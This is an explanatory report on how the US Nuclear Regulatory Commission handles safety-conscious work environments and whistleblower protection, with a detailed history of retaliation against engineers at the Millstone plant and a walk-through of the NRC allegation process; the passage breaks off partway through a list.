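# Chilled work environments at US nuclear plants and what their oversight suggests for frontier AI developers

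## What the NRC expects when plant workers raise safety concerns

A chilled work environment is a workplace where people hold back safety concerns because they expect retaliation or have seen managers discourage speaking up. The term has a regulatory meaning in the US nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and oversees civilian nuclear power, takes concerns directly from plant workers, publishes how many it receives about each site, and treats it as a safety problem in itself when workers stop raising concerns. Companies that train the most capable AI models face a similar problem, because the people best placed to notice a hazard work for the company that would have to slow down to fix it.

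The company that holds a plant's licence, the licensee, is mainly responsible for running it safely. The plant's mechanics, operators and engineers know the equipment in more detail than an outside inspector can. According to the NRC's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), the policy statement on which the later guidance builds, people across the industry raise and resolve hundreds of concerns every day. The NRC accepts that some turn out to be minor or mistaken, and worries more about concerns that nobody raises.

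### Four routes for one concern

Suppose an instrument technician finds that a pressure gauge drifts a week after every calibration. The obvious step is to tell her supervisor, who can act the same day. She can also enter the problem in the corrective action program, the plant's ordinary system for recording problems. Staff rank each issue by safety significance and track it until they resolve it. If she would rather use neither, many plants have an employee concerns program (ECP), a company office that takes safety concerns outside the normal chain of command and investigates them impartially. She can also report the problem to the NRC.

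The NRC wants all four channels to work because they fail in different ways. A supervisor responsible for meeting a restart date may not want to hear about a faulty gauge. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) suggests training managers to recognize when production goals make them less receptive to concerns. The corrective action program tracks broken equipment well, but it is an awkward place to report that one's own manager is ignoring broken equipment. An ECP can protect a worker's identity, but the company still pays its staff, and small details can undo that protection. For example, the NRC pointed out that workers can't visit the ECP office discreetly if it is in too visible a spot. The NRC is independent of the company, but it doesn't own the gauge, so it can't replace it.

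That last point explains why the agency describes itself as a "safety valve" and not a substitute forum. It normally expects workers to tell their employer before or at the same time as they come to the NRC, though they are free to contact the agency at any time. Some commenters on the draft of the 1996 statement objected that this expectation would keep people from coming at all. In response, the NRC deleted a sentence about workers' duty to inform their employer but kept the expectation. It also warned licensees that it would look closely at any case in which a company punished someone for going to the regulator first.

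The NRC also cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from how a worker chooses to raise a concern. Some people avoid line management even at a well-run plant, and their concerns may be sound. Patterns across many workers are more informative. In the 2005 guidance, the NRC suggested that large licensees compare the number of allegations (claims of wrongdoing or inadequacy that people send to the NRC) with the number of concerns workers raise internally, and track what share is anonymous. It added that no single indicator is enough to identify a weakness.

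### A good environment, a chill, and a chilled workplace

The NRC wants plants to have a safety-conscious work environment (SCWE), where management encourages employees to raise safety concerns, and employees can do so without fear of retaliation and get a prompt answer. When the technician raises her concern about the gauge in an SCWE, her supervisor thanks her, engineering checks the gauge, and a few days later somebody tells her what they found, even if the gauge was fine. A plant that never punishes anyone for raising concerns but leaves reports unanswered does not meet the definition.

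A chilling effect occurs when an event, decision or policy change makes people believe that safety concerns are being suppressed or discouraged. For example, an operator might admit to opening the wrong valve and get a poor appraisal a month later. If his crew believe the two are linked, that is enough to keep the next person from admitting a mistake, even if the appraisal had another cause. The NRC therefore advises managers to consider how a disciplinary decision will look to other workers, even when it is justified, and to explain it as far as privacy allows. It also suggests a holding period, in which the company postpones the action or maintains the worker's pay and benefits while it reviews the dispute.

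A work environment is chilled when a chilling effect reaches several people, crews, departments or levels of the organization. For example, during a refuelling outage, mechanics on two shifts and some radiation protection staff might all stop writing up small defects, and experienced workers might tell new arrivals not to bother. The 2005 guidance defines the term more narrowly, as an environment in which employees don't raise concerns because they fear retaliation. The broader definition is more useful because people also stop raising concerns when they conclude that reporting is pointless.

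### Five legal layers, two of them binding

Five texts govern all this, and they differ sharply in force.

| Text | Kind | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act | Statute | The Labor Department can order an employer to reinstate and compensate a worker |
| 10 CFR 50.7 | NRC regulation | The NRC can take enforcement action against a company that retaliates |
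| 1996 policy statement | Policy | Nothing by itself |
| Regulatory Issue Summary (RIS) 2005-18 | Guidance | Nothing, not even a written reply |
| 2011 safety culture policy statement | Policy | Nothing by itself |

Congress added the statutory protection in 1978 and renumbered it as section 211 in 1992. The section, titled *Employee protection* in the U.S. Code, bars an employer from firing or otherwise disadvantaging a worker for telling the employer about an alleged violation of nuclear safety law, for refusing to take part in an illegal practice after pointing it out, for testifying, or for starting or assisting a proceeding. It covers contractors' employees as well as the licensee's. According to the 2005 guidance, the Labor Department and the courts have read protected activity broadly, which matters for workers who find a lawful practice dangerous because the wording ties several of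 these protections to alleged violations.

The worker has 180 days to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, up from 30 before 1992. She must show that her protected act contributed to the employer's action against her. If she does, the employer is liable unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The Secretary is supposed to investigate within 30 days and issue an order within 90. If the worker wins, the employer must give her the job back with back pay and may also have to pay damages. She can recover her legal costs too. Since 2005, a worker who has waited a year without a final decision can start again in a federal district court, unless she caused the delay in bad faith.

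A less obvious provision separates safety hazards from related employment disputes. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation complaint is pending. It also may not treat a finding of no retaliation as evidence that the hazard doesn't exist, since a worker can lose her employment case and still be right about the hazard.

The second binding requirement is the NRC's own rule, 10 CFR 50.7, *Employee protection* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). It prohibits discrimination against employees for protected activities. Discrimination here means an adverse employment action that an employer takes at least partly because the worker raised a safety concern, such as dismissal, a denied promotion, a poor appraisal, a transfer to a worse job or the loss of site access. Unlike section 211, 50.7 does not get workers their jobs back. The NRC instead takes civil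 or criminal enforcement action against the licensee, the contractor and sometimes the individual supervisor.

Employers were slow to understand this protection. In 1984, after a run of complaints to the Labor Department, the NRC issued a notice drawing attention to 50.7. It thought some of the complaints might have arisen because employers didn't know the rule. At least one licensee disputed that the protection covered workers who had complained only inside the company. The NRC held that it did in a 1986 letter to Duke Power, which it later summarized in *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations*, and in 1992 Congress amended the statute to cover workers who notify their employer. Without that reading, the law would have protected workers who used the fourth route but not the first three, giving them a reason to bypass their employer.

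Workers who raise concerns can still be disciplined on other grounds, and section 211 doesn't protect a worker who deliberately causes a violation without direction from the employer. Companies also can't make any employment or settlement agreement that would discourage a worker from giving information to the NRC, at least under the related rule for packaging and transporting radioactive material, which is reprinted in FindLaw's *Employee protection*.

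### Expected, though not required

The law prohibits retaliation against workers who raise safety concerns, but no regulation requires a safety conscious work environment (SCWE). In its 2005 guidance, the NRC described such an environment as "expected, although not required by regulation".

The expectation dates from the 1996 statement, which the NRC issued amid concern about the treatment of engineers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. A review team had recommended a policy statement in January 1994, after questions about how well the NRC itself dealt with retaliation. The NRC said the statement's expectations and suggestions created no new requirements, and even an employee concerns program (ECP) is optional. If retaliation against a particular person shows that a licensee has failed to build a good environment, the NRC can take enforcement action, but it does so for breach of the rule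 against retaliation.

RIS 2005-18 added no requirements, but it gave more detailed advice on training, surveys, exit interviews, contractor oversight and the review of disciplinary decisions before they take effect. The NRC told licensees that its inspectors would not use the guidance to judge plants beyond what they already did. The 2011 policy statement covered safety culture as a whole. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2014), a brochure on that text, defines safety culture as the values and behaviours that come from a shared commitment to put safety ahead of competing goals. "Environment for Raising Concerns" is one of its nine traits, along with others such as personal accountability and a questioning attitude. The agency also says in the brochure that the policy statement is not a regulation.

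The NRC's usual reason for stopping short of a rule is that its licensees differ too much. Some have so few employees and such a simple management structure that a separate concerns office would make little sense. The agency prefers that each licensee consider its own headcount, the complexity and hazard of its operations, and its history of allegations. It also argued in 1996 that the most effective improvements come from inside a company, and that an alternative program's success depends mainly on management's visible support and on how employees see the program. Some commenters on the draft objected even to this softer text, saying that its passages on overseeing contractors amounted to new requirements. They said the NRC had not followed the procedure required by law and by its backfit rule, which limits new demands on existing licensees.

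The argument against relying on an expectation instead of a rule is that an expectation is harder to enforce. The NRC can apply 50.7 if a licensee fires the technician for reporting the gauge, but it has nothing to cite under that rule if technicians across the plant have quietly stopped reporting gauges and nobody has been retaliated against. By the time someone is, the rest of the workforce may already have concluded that reporting is risky. A 1999 petition sought rulemaking on SCWE training for managers, and the NRC denied it in 2004. In 2005, nine years after the original statement, the agency reported that it still saw weaknesses in the work environment at all types of facilities it regulates.

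That admission weakens the case for the voluntary approach, but it doesn't prove that a rule would have worked better. Retaliation also continued after it became illegal in 1978. The argument from size is weaker than it looks for power reactors, which are large and complicated workplaces. The NRC already writes separate regulations for different kinds of licensee, so it could have required an SCWE at reactors and exempted small firms. A better defence of the voluntary approach is that trust is hard to mandate. A company can provide a required office, training course and annual survey without its workers trusting any of them. In 2005 the NRC warned that following the practices in its own guidance might not improve matters without further effort by site management. Even without a rule, the NRC can still put pressure on a licensee, mainly by sending a chilling effect letter, in which it tells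 the company that its work environment is chilled and asks what it will do about it.

### What the 2025–2026 rewrite has changed

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations and guidance within 18 months. So far the texts on raising concerns have barely changed. The NRC cannot change Section 211, because only Congress can amend a statute. The NRC's *Commission Policy Statements*, a list the agency updated on 27 August 2026, still included the 1996 and 2011 statements under their original citations. Its *Safety Conscious Work Environment* page, last reviewed in December 2025, still referred readers to RIS 2005-18.

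The status of 50.7 is less certain. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a table of the rewrite as of March 2026, lists a dozen completed or pending rules that affect Part 50, which contains 50.7, but doesn't specify which sections they affect. The broadest, a 553-page proposal of 1 July 2026, contains 17 measures on licensing, siting, construction and other matters. None of the measures described in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* concerns employee protection. The near-identical rule for Part 52 reactor licences was still in force in July, according to *Employee protection* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations.

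One small change, an amendment of 30 March 2026, appears to widen coverage. It added Part 53, the new framework for licensing reactors of any technology, to section 19.20, a general ban on employment discrimination by NRC licensees that is also headed *Employee protection* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The NRC (2026) also revised its Enforcement Policy with effect from 27 February. The policy guides the sanctions for retaliation, so revising it could alter what 50.7 means in practice without changing the rule's text. The July proposal is not final. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said he expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

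## How engineers at Millstone were silenced, 1989 to 1996

The Millstone station in Waterford, Connecticut, had three reactors and an employee concerns program called the Nuclear Safety Concerns Program. By the summer of 1996 all three reactors were out of service, and an NRC review group had concluded that managers had not tolerated dissenting views for at least several years. Engineers kept quiet without being ordered to, because they could see what happened to colleagues who spoke up.

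Engineers also had a financial reason to be cautious about speaking up. *Nuclear Warriors*, the March 1996 Time cover story that made Millstone notorious, reported that the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, rewarded employees who didn't raise costly safety issues and reduced the bonuses of those who compromised productivity. The company replied that it also gave separate bonuses to people who did raise safety issues.

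Time magazine also counted two dozen employees who claimed that the company had fired or demoted them in recent years for raising safety concerns. The NRC or a Labor Department judge upheld a handful of complaints from this period. In the largest dispute, over layoffs in January 1996, NRC reviewers could not establish that the company had retaliated against people who had complained.

### An unwelcome answer about emergency cooling

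In August 1989 an engineer from the company's corporate office began a temporary assignment at Unit 1. The reactor's licence required a working emergency system, known as FWCI, to pump water into the core after a pipe break. Other engineers had agreed in June that the system worked. In early November a manager asked the new engineer to evaluate it formally. About a week later the engineer concluded that the plant could not rely on the system if a pipe broke while outside power was also lost. The company reported the problem to the NRC on 17 November, after several days of meetings.

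He had won the technical argument, but in March 1990 the company gave someone else a permanent job at Unit 1 that he had applied for. Colleagues had apparently heard the opening described as his.

NRC investigators interviewed about thirty witnesses. On 10 September 1993 the agency wrote to the company that the investigators had reported an apparent violation of the rule against retaliation. They believed Unit 1 management had harassed the engineer to influence his evaluation, then denied him the job because of his conclusions. The NRC called the violation "apparent" because the company still had the right to reply.

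Northeast Utilities denied all of it. Its executive vice president for nuclear operations, Opeka (1994), told the NRC that the manager had only asked "probing questions" to help the engineer with his analysis. The company argued that the manager was unlikely to want to suppress an evaluation he had assigned himself, and said other engineers dismissed his abrupt manner as personal style. It also said the acting manager who led the job interviews had played no direct part in the cooling dispute. By its account, he rated another candidate first and inferred from the engineer's answers that the engineer considered himself overqualified and would dislike the routine work. The company also argued that a violation required intent to retaliate, and that harassment had to be severe enough for a reasonable nuclear worker to find the workplace abusive.

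Some of this is persuasive, particularly the point about who assigned the evaluation. But the company also acknowledged that the interviewer knew beforehand that another manager considered the engineer unsuitable. It conceded an "obvious connection" between his performance during the cooling dispute and management's opinion of him as a candidate. It considered this lawful because almost all engineering work at a nuclear plant involves raising or judging safety issues, and managers have to be able to assess that work. However, a colleague watching this couldn't tell whether the engineer had lost the job for his manner or for his conclusion. The colleague also had no official guidance for a long time, because the company settled with the engineer after confidential talks between lawyers, and the NRC's letter came almost four years after the evaluation.

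### The transmitters at Unit 3

Managers at Unit 3 had already tried to change an engineer's conclusion more directly. In 1986, five of twelve Rosemount transmitters, sensors that measure pressure or water level, failed in one of the reactor's protection systems. According to case studies by the NRC (1999), the engineer who evaluated the failures judged them a significant safety hazard, which required the company to notify the agency. His section manager told him to revise the evaluation and, when he refused, changed the finding. An internal review board later overturned the manager's version, and the company reported the matter in March 1988.

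Paul Blanch, a company engineer whom a leading industry journal had named engineer of the year, also pursued the problem of the faulty instruments. Time reported that he then suffered company-wide harassment and that the NRC fined Northeast Utilities over his case. In *Millstone Unit 3*, NRC investigator Wilson (1992) reported on harassment by management and an attempt to conceal legitimate safety concerns. Blanch left the company but later told an NRC meeting that he had returned as a consultant to its employee concerns program.

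Another engineer testified in the investigation that he would take a safety concern to the NRC rather than raise it inside Northeast Utilities. The company laid him off in January 1996. The NRC reviewers did not find that his testimony caused the layoff, for reasons explained below.

### George Galatis and the spent fuel pool

Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. During refuelling, the crew moves some of it into a deep pool of water, where a cooling system carries the heat away. The heat declines over time, so the system has less to remove if the crew waits longer before moving the fuel and moves less of it.

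The safety analysis for Unit 1 assumed that crews would move about a third of the core into the spent fuel pool. They had been moving all 580 fuel assemblies, and George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, later alleged that this had gone on for 20 years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant*. Christianity Today reported that crews had sometimes begun unloading as soon as 65 hours after shutdown instead of waiting the required 250, and that this saved two weeks of downtime. If the pool's cooling failed with that much hot fuel in it, the water could boil and release radioactive steam into the plant.

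Galatis found the discrepancy by accident in March 1992. He was ordering a part for the pool's cooling system and needed to know how much heat the system had to handle, but the safety report had no such calculation for the plant's actual practice. He told Time that the plant was putting 23 million BTUs of heat into a pool that engineers had analysed for 8 million.

The dispute that followed lasted more than three years. In January 1993 Galatis met the director of nuclear licensing and asked the company to bring in a consultant, Holtec International. Holtec agreed with him that nobody had properly analysed the safety of the pool, and later warned that the pool could reach 216°F if it lost its primary cooling. In May Galatis wrote to Eric DeBarba, the vice president of nuclear engineering, and threatened to go to the NRC. DeBarba set up a task force to deal with what people had begun to call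 "George's issues". In October Galatis wrote to the company president and to John Opeka, the head of the nuclear group. Opeka objected to Galatis's abrasive tone but hired another consulting firm, which also agreed with Galatis.

The company then turned to Jim Partlow, a retired NRC official. In December 1993, according to Time, Partlow questioned Galatis for four hours about his "agenda" and "motives". Partlow changed his mind once Galatis showed him the technical reports. In March 1994 he wrote two memos that supported Galatis, criticized the company's slow response and suggested rewarding him for working within its system. The company created another task force and left the cooling system as it was, but it started moving the fuel in stages for the spring refuelling. It also formally told the NRC that Unit 1 might have been operating outside its design basis, the conditions for which engineers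 had designed and analysed it. Companies had 30 days to report such a condition, and Galatis had explained the problem to the licensing director more than a year earlier.

DeBarba defended the company's handling of the issue, telling Time that Galatis and Holtec had used overly conservative calculations, that the pool had never boiled, and that the staff would have had plenty of time to correct a problem. He pointed to a 1977 NRC statement that seemed to allow moving the full core when operations required it. He called the dispute a legitimate professional disagreement and said nobody had ever questioned Galatis's honesty. The NRC considered the practice common and safe at plants whose cooling systems could handle the heat, but Time reported that Millstone's system had not been designed to do so. The company was entitled to seek a second opinion on a costly claim, but it is harder to justify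 seeking a third and fourth after the earlier ones had all supported Galatis.

On 21 August 1995 Galatis petitioned the NRC over the practice, even though he had seen how the company treated Blanch. An engineer with less patience or a smaller problem could reasonably have decided a petition wasn't worth the trouble.

### Two supervisors lose their posts, November 1993

While Galatis was still writing memos, the company reorganized its engineering department and demoted 19 supervisors. Two of them had spent the previous two years in disputes over safety. An independent team later re-examined their complaints, along with those of other workers, for the NRC's *Millstone Units 1, 2, and 3* (1999). The team's case studies give the most detailed account of the demotions of any source on Millstone.

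One supervisor had to judge whether a valve at Unit 1 still sealed properly. It had gone 22 years without maintenance, and he had no money to test it. He concluded that it would leak, which put the reactor's containment in doubt. But he wrote up two options, shutting the plant down or running it until the next refuelling. He later admitted to investigators that he had been "passing the buck" to give management a way to avoid a shutdown. He also put continued operation first in the write-up when colleagues asked him to, and deleted a remark about deficiencies in the licence at the request of a member of the licensing department.

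The supervisor still put his conclusion in writing, but he softened it because he knew which answer management preferred. This kind of silence is less visible than refusing to report a problem. Even so, a director rejected his conclusion and relied on licensing information from a law firm. An outside firm tested the valve only after the reorganization, and found its reliability unacceptable. Supervisors and staff at Unit 1 then voted 17 to 1 that the containment was not in working order. In a 1995 memorandum on the lessons of the three-year episode, a manager wrote that "a chilling environment existed" and that staff were "reluctant and afraid".

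The same supervisor had also backed an engineer who believed Unit 1 was handling spent fuel in breach of its licence, and he had warned DeBarba that this engineer might go to the NRC. The NRC blacked out the engineer's name, but the description fits Galatis.

The other supervisor said that the company's program for testing motor-operated valves was behind the schedule it had given the NRC, and asked for more money and staff. Within days, managers took the program away from him without explanation. They also took away his work on a set of heat exchangers after he found that the equipment should not run for long. In September 1993 a manager filed a formal incident report about an error in that analysis that the supervisor had already corrected. The supervisor replied in October with an angry memo, and a director allegedly told the supervisor's manager, "I can make or break you." The director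 denied saying so, but the NRC reviewers thought it more likely than not that he had. About a month later the supervisor lost his post.

A group of executives chose the new supervisors at a motel in Cromwell, Connecticut. For more senior jobs the company had used structured assessments, partly to avoid favouritism. At this meeting they had no performance appraisals and considered a candidate only if someone in the room proposed him. An engineer who had argued with those present therefore needed one of them to propose him. The company later destroyed some of the records, saying this protected confidentiality.

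Northeast Utilities said that it had fewer posts to fill and chose the people who fit best, and that nobody at the meeting had discussed safety concerns. The reviewers had no direct evidence of retaliation and relied on the odd selection process, the sequence of events and the men's appraisals, which rated both highly for teamwork, interpersonal skills and customer service, the qualities the company said it wanted. They concluded that the company had discriminated against both men, and in April 1999 the agency issued notices of violation over the demotions, according to records the NRC (2024) released.

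One of the demoted men filed a complaint with the Nuclear Safety Concerns Program, the internal concerns office. Its director asked everybody he interviewed the same ten questions, and did not speak to any of the other demoted supervisors or the new ones. He did not check whether the people chosen had better appraisals. His seven-page report devoted half a page to discrimination and found none. The NRC reviewers called the investigation shallow and thought the report defended management. An engineer who heard about this had little reason to take his own complaint to that office.

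### A reassurance, then a dismissal

In November 1994 a supervisor of electrical engineers at Unit 2 was working on the system that detects pipe breaks and starts the emergency pumps. He reported that his manager had threatened people with dismissal if the project prolonged the refuelling outage. The manager said he had meant only that everybody involved might suffer if the project went badly.

This time the internal channel seemed to work. The supervisor went to the concerns office, which contacted DeBarba. DeBarba told the manager to be careful with his words and assured the supervisor that the company would not fire him over something like this, which made the supervisor feel "pretty good".

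The company fired the supervisor on 2 August 1995 for "performance deficiencies and poor supervisory judgment". It cited a test that had gone wrong in July. Senior managers said they had adopted a stricter policy under which supervisors who failed would leave the company instead of being demoted. His superior had noticed the behaviour he held the supervisor responsible for, but had never coached anyone about it. When the supervisor appealed, a committee of three vice presidents agreed that he had performed badly, but found that nobody had told him so clearly enough to give him a chance to improve. The NRC reviewers later concluded that his dismissal was at least partly retaliation.

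Contract workers also risked retaliation. In December 1995 a Labor Department judge found that Northeast Utilities' nuclear subsidiary and a contractor had discriminated against Adam McNiece, a radiation protection technician who had raised concerns with his managers and the NRC. The company denied this and asked for reconsideration, but the NRC adopted the judge's finding and proposed a $100,000 penalty (*Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty*, 1996). The agency had already penalized the company twice for discrimination since May 1993.

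### The layoffs of January 1996

On 11 January 1996 the company began dismissing 102 employees from its nuclear organization. It wanted to cut 250 jobs because it expected deregulation to bring more competition. Early retirement accounted for 144 of the cuts. Managers scored each employee on ten qualities, including job performance, teamwork and "commitment to change", and the lowest scorers were at risk of dismissal.

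As a precaution, the company told managers not to consider whether anyone had raised safety concerns. Senior officers then drew up a confidential list of 43 people who were due to lose their jobs and had raised a concern of any kind, including ordinary grievances. Lawyers compared those employees' scores and appraisals with those of the people ranked just above them. This "added assurance" review did not save anybody's job. Nineteen people on the list kept their jobs for other reasons, so 24 of the 102 who left had been on it.

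The list included only people whom the company had already marked for dismissal, and it defined a concern very broadly, so it makes the layoffs look worse than a narrower count does. More than 90 employees had taken safety concerns to Millstone's internal concerns office since January 1990. The company laid off five of them, or about 5 percent, compared with roughly 3 percent of all the employees it had scored. The gap amounts to about two people, which is too few to show whether raising concerns made a layoff more likely.

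The NRC reviewers examined the cases of several employees who said the company had targeted them. All had ranked at the bottom of their groups, and their peers confirmed weaknesses such as slow work or a narrow range of skills. The reviewers could not conclude that retaliation had contributed. An NRC investigator and an earlier agency task force had been more suspicious, in part because some managers had first planned to refill the vacated positions. The company had also thrown away about 3,000 score sheets for the people it kept, so nobody could check whether it had treated outspoken employees more harshly. The reviewers did not infer a bad motive from the disposal.

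The case of one well-known whistleblower shows a limit of the company's precautions. Mario Bonaca, a director, had increased the man's score because the man had raised safety concerns. DeBarba objected that the rules forbade managers to consider such activity, and the score went back down. The man was on the dismissal list until senior management took him off it. DeBarba was applying the rule correctly, but if years of conflict had already lowered someone's appraisals, the rule also kept managers from correcting for that.

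In January 1996, the remaining employees saw colleagues who had testified to the NRC or raised safety problems leave along with others, and the company had given them years of reasons to believe this was retaliation. The review team did not report its legal conclusion until March 1999, too late to matter to them.

### Five years of audits

Northeast Utilities' own staff and consultants kept describing the problem to the company, as the NRC (1996) recounted when it published its review group's conclusions. The table also includes a 1991 report by Bonaca, which Time obtained, and later findings from the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996).

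| Date | Reviewer | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Bonaca, then director of engineering | A "cultural problem", forgotten or unresolved faults, tolerance of deliberate rule-breaking |
| August 1991 | Company task group on allegations | Little trust or respect between employees and managers |
| May 1995 | Outside evaluators | The culture of the 1980s persisted, and old attitudes still kept problems from coming out |
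| January 1996 | Company team on employee concerns | An ineffective concerns program and an "arrogant" management style |
| July 1996 | Company team on declining performance | Weak leadership, standards and interpersonal skills |

The January 1996 review is the most useful of these because the company's own team tried to explain why the earlier ones had failed. The team found that managers had not carried out past recommendations in a coordinated way and that nobody was accountable for doing so. It also found that managers generally could not admit when they were wrong and that executives had never properly supported the concerns program. Like earlier reviews, this one found that management tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns instead of rewarding them. Time reported that, according to an internal document from the same year, 38 percent of employees did not trust management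 enough to raise concerns willingly, because of a "shoot the messenger" attitude.

The NRC's review group started work in December 1995, looked back over ten years of cases and published its findings in October 1996. It reached much the same conclusions. The group listed seven causes, including poor problem solving, insensitivity to employees, reluctance to admit mistakes and a badly run concerns program, and traced all of them to top managers who had failed to lead a change in attitudes. Employees also believed that the company didn't properly discipline managers who had retaliated. "None of the findings of this team are new", the group wrote. It also criticized the NRC's own handling of Millstone.

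The audits failed because each one went to the managers whose conduct it criticized, and until 1996 nobody outside the company made those managers act on it. The McNiece case shows how slowly they moved even under pressure. A Labor Department official first found discrimination in July 1995. When the NRC set its penalty almost a year later, it gave the company no credit for corrective action because many of the measures were still being planned.

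Bernard Fox, the chief executive, told Time that the company had been working on the problem but that "making fundamental change in a complex, technical environment is really hard". He was probably partly right. The NRC's group saw growing awareness among managers and was impressed by ordinary employees' commitment to improving the plant. Still, Fox had received Bonaca's report in 1991, and five years was too long to leave the concerns office unfixed.

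### Many allegations from a reluctant workforce

People outside the plant could see that something was wrong well before the reviews came out. The NRC received an average of 42 allegations a year from Millstone over the ten years the review group studied, and another count from the period puts the figure at about 50. An NRC study cited by Time found that workers at Northeast Utilities filed safety and harassment allegations at three times the industry average. The NRC (1997) reported that Millstone had more allegations than any other plant in the first eight months of fiscal 1996.

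In January 1996 the NRC put Millstone on its Watch List of plants with significant weaknesses. The Time cover story followed in March. The company had shut down each of the three reactors to deal with particular problems, and in June the NRC moved them to the list's most serious category, so they could not restart without a vote of the agency's commissioners. The Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (1997), which Connecticut's legislature created in 1996 to monitor the state's reactors, blamed cost cutting and an arrogant management style. It also held the NRC partly responsible for letting the situation continue for years.

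Millstone's workers reported more allegations to the NRC than workers at any other plant. The review group took the large number as evidence that the company's own programs weren't resolving concerns. This is consistent with engineers being silenced inside the company, since an engineer whose supervisor ignores him, or whose complaint gets half a page from the concerns office, can only turn to the NRC. The witness in the transmitter case had said in advance that he would go to the NRC first.

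The people who went to the NRC were also a small part of the workforce. The company had scored about 3,000 employees across its nuclear organization for the layoffs, so 42 allegations a year could come from a few dozen determined people while most of their colleagues said nothing. The subject matter also fits this explanation, since the NRC said the vast majority of the concerns and allegations had little safety significance, although many involved potentially important problems with procedures or quality checks and a few proved significant for safety. The high number of allegations therefore did not mean that the serious problems were reaching the regulator.

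The strongest evidence that employees were holding back was the large number of deficiencies that inspectors and the company found at all three reactors when they looked closely in 1996. The NRC reasoned that people who worked beside that equipment every day should have reported more of these problems, and concluded that some employees had been reluctant to identify safety issues. On 24 October 1996 it ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and to hire an independent overseer before restarting any of the reactors.

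## Handling a concern sent to the NRC, from receipt to closure

Engineers at Millstone who gave up on their managers could still take a concern to the NRC. *Management of Allegations* (2024), the NRC's Management Directive 8.8, sets out how staff handle such concerns today: who may learn the worker's name, who decides how to check the claim, and what staff tell the worker. Its companion, the *Allegation Manual* (2016), covers the same steps in more detail.

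An invented case illustrates the procedure. Lena, a mechanic at a plant with two reactors, works on the emergency diesel generators, which power safety equipment when the grid fails. Bolts on a fuel line support keep coming loose. She has reported them twice in the corrective action program, and both times the company tightened the bolts and closed the report without finding out why they loosen. She has also seen expired sealant in the warehouse. On 3 March she phones the NRC about both problems.

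### Intake, with or without a name

The NRC sets no threshold for concerns that meet its definition of an allegation. A worker can raise one with any NRC employee, in person, by phone, by email or on paper, and staff may also pick one up from a newspaper or social media. One exclusion from the definition is a problem already in the plant's corrective action program, unless the worker can explain why the company has mishandled it or is going to. This keeps the NRC from duplicating repairs already under way. The exclusion would apply to Lena's bolts if she couldn't point out that the company has closed the same problem twice.

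A worker who calls the NRC with a concern may prefer not to give her name. If she stays anonymous, her name can't leak from the file, but the NRC may be unable to ask her follow-up questions or write to her with the result. The NRC employee who takes the call should tell her that the agency can see her phone number, and ask whether it may call that number in the rare case that public safety requires it. They can also agree on a code phrase so she can prove she is the same person if she calls back. She can't speak off the record, because the NRC treats everything it hears as official.

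The NRC gives some protection to everyone who brings an allegation, but a worker who is still too afraid to talk may be able to get a signed confidentiality agreement. The NRC then takes extra care when contacting her, such as using plain envelopes and rental cars. If staff want to reveal her name to the company over her objection, they have to go to the agency's commissioners. Because workers already have some protection without these agreements, the NRC reserves them for information it can't otherwise get and for special circumstances, and doesn't offer them for retaliation claims. A worker who turns one down and still withholds relevant information may face a subpoena if the NRC knows how to reach her.

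Lena gives the NRC her name on its usual terms. The NRC employee who receives her allegation should send it within five days to an allegation coordinator, who numbers it and opens a file. Staff can retrieve the file only by that number, and the NRC prohibits them from keeping a separate list that matches numbers to names.

### Limits of identity protection

The NRC promises to make all reasonable efforts not to disclose a worker's identity outside the agency. If the company asks whether Lena has complained, the agency will normally neither confirm nor deny it. Inside the NRC, only people who need her name for their work should have it. Under the directive, a manager can give inspectors identifying details if they need them to evaluate the concern. The firm rule against passing on her name covers inspectors who have no part in her case. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, a guide from the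 advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, says the inspectors who examine an allegation don't know who made it, but Lena shouldn't count on that.

The NRC may have to disclose a worker's identity outside the agency because of an urgent safety threat, a court order, an enforcement hearing, or the needs of Congress or another government agency. Freedom of information law can also require disclosure, although the NRC normally blacks out names and any identifying details. The Office of Investigations, which looks into deliberate violations, can disclose her identity to further a case. A worker can also lose protection through her own actions. If she claims retaliation, the NRC can't keep her identity from her employer, because it can't investigate how the company treated her without telling the company who she is.

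Staff should explain these limits during the first conversation if they can, and otherwise in a letter. The list is long enough to put some callers off, but early disclosure is still better for the program, because a worker who first hears of one of these limits when her manager confronts her is likely to warn her colleagues.

### Inspect the plant or ask the company?

An Allegation Review Board should meet by 2 April, 30 days after the call. It has at least three members: a senior manager as chair, the coordinator and someone else from the responsible office. Investigators and lawyers should join if the allegation involves retaliation or deliberate violations. The board considers how much each concern matters for safety, then decides how to check it, who should do so and by when.

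Until the board meets, staff generally don't check the allegation or discuss it with the company. This prevents an inspector from exposing the worker who raised it, but a fault can go unexamined for a month. The NRC therefore acts at once on what it calls an overriding safety issue, a possible immediate or significant threat to public health, safety or security.

The board's hardest choice is whether the NRC should inspect the problem itself or send the company a request for information. The NRC wants staff to send a request "whenever possible and appropriate". The company has the equipment, records and people on site, so it can often fix a fault quickly. It may also learn about its own safety culture, and the NRC can see how it treats a concern. A request probably saves inspectors' time as well.

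The main argument against a request is that the company may work out who complained. The NRC leaves out the worker's name and other identifying details, but sometimes the problem is enough to identify her. Three mechanics work on the generators at Lena's plant, and she is the only one who has reported the bolts. If a letter arrives about loose bolts on a fuel line support, her supervisor will know who called. A request also leaves the company to investigate itself, which would have been a poor choice at Millstone.

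The NRC has rules for these situations. Staff generally don't send a request if they can't describe the concern without revealing the worker, unless she understands that risk and has no objection. They also avoid one if:

- it could compromise an investigation or inspection;
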